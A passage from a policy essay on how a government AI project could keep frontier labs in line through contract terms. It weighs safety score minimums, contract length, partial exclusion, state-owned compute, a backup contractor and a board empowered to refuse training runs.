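The contract could set a minimum score for safety, like Brookhaven's minimum for each goal. The score should measure precautions and prompt reporting, since counting incidents would encourage the lab to hide them. With such a minimum, officials may have to fail a lab whose other work is outstanding, and they may prefer to raise a borderline safety score instead.

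Short terms would strengthen the threat because the project would be more likely to last until it could drop the lab. A project with a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year has only a 17 per cent chance of lasting five more years. Under a five-year contract, the lab in the example would resist a gain of only up to about $24 million in the first year. That limit rises to $153 million if the project can drop the lab at the end of each year, or to about $97 million if it always keeps the lab for one more year after that.

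The extra year might be worth the weaker incentive, because it would give the lab a reason to hire people and build tools for the project. The project could also review the lab between training runs, so that it could drop the lab without abandoning a half-trained model. Belfield noted in 2024 that companies carried out frontier training runs only once or twice a year, and that the most capable systems took months to train.

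Partial exclusion, in which the government keeps the lab but gives the next model or some of the lab's computing power to another contractor, would be easier to carry out. Suppose this costs the lab 40 per cent of the value of its place, and the government would do it for 90 per cent of the breaches it saw. The limit then rises from $153 million to about $184 million, because the higher chance of a penalty more than makes up for the smaller loss. But the lab would still have access to the project's secrets, and officials might use partial exclusion even when they ought to remove the lab altogether.

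The government could own the computers as well as the weights. A dropped lab would then lose the chips it had been using, and its successor could start work on the same machines. This would be very expensive. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a 5-gigawatt data centre and a total investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Government ownership would also put a powerful model under direct state control, which some labs and allied governments might find more worrying than a careless contractor.

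The threat of replacement would be more credible if the project kept a second contractor with its own staff and enough computing power to take over. If this doubled the chance that the government would drop the first lab, the limit would double to $306 million. In the earlier example of a project reimbursing $25 billion a year, a second lab with a fifth of that budget would cost $5 billion a year. Deterrence alone would not justify that expense, so the second lab would also need to do useful work.

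A rival lab could test the first lab's models, which would also raise the chance of finding a lapse. However, if the rival stood to gain the work, it would have a reason to exaggerate faults, and the first lab might hurry to stay ahead of it. The project could reduce these pressures by having its own staff check serious findings before moving any work.

The project would need the power to stop the lab directly when the temptations were largest. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or refuse the training of new models. If the government also controlled the computers, a lab could not continue a training run that the board had refused, however much it stood to gain. The board would still need the lab's staff to tell it when a test result looked wrong.
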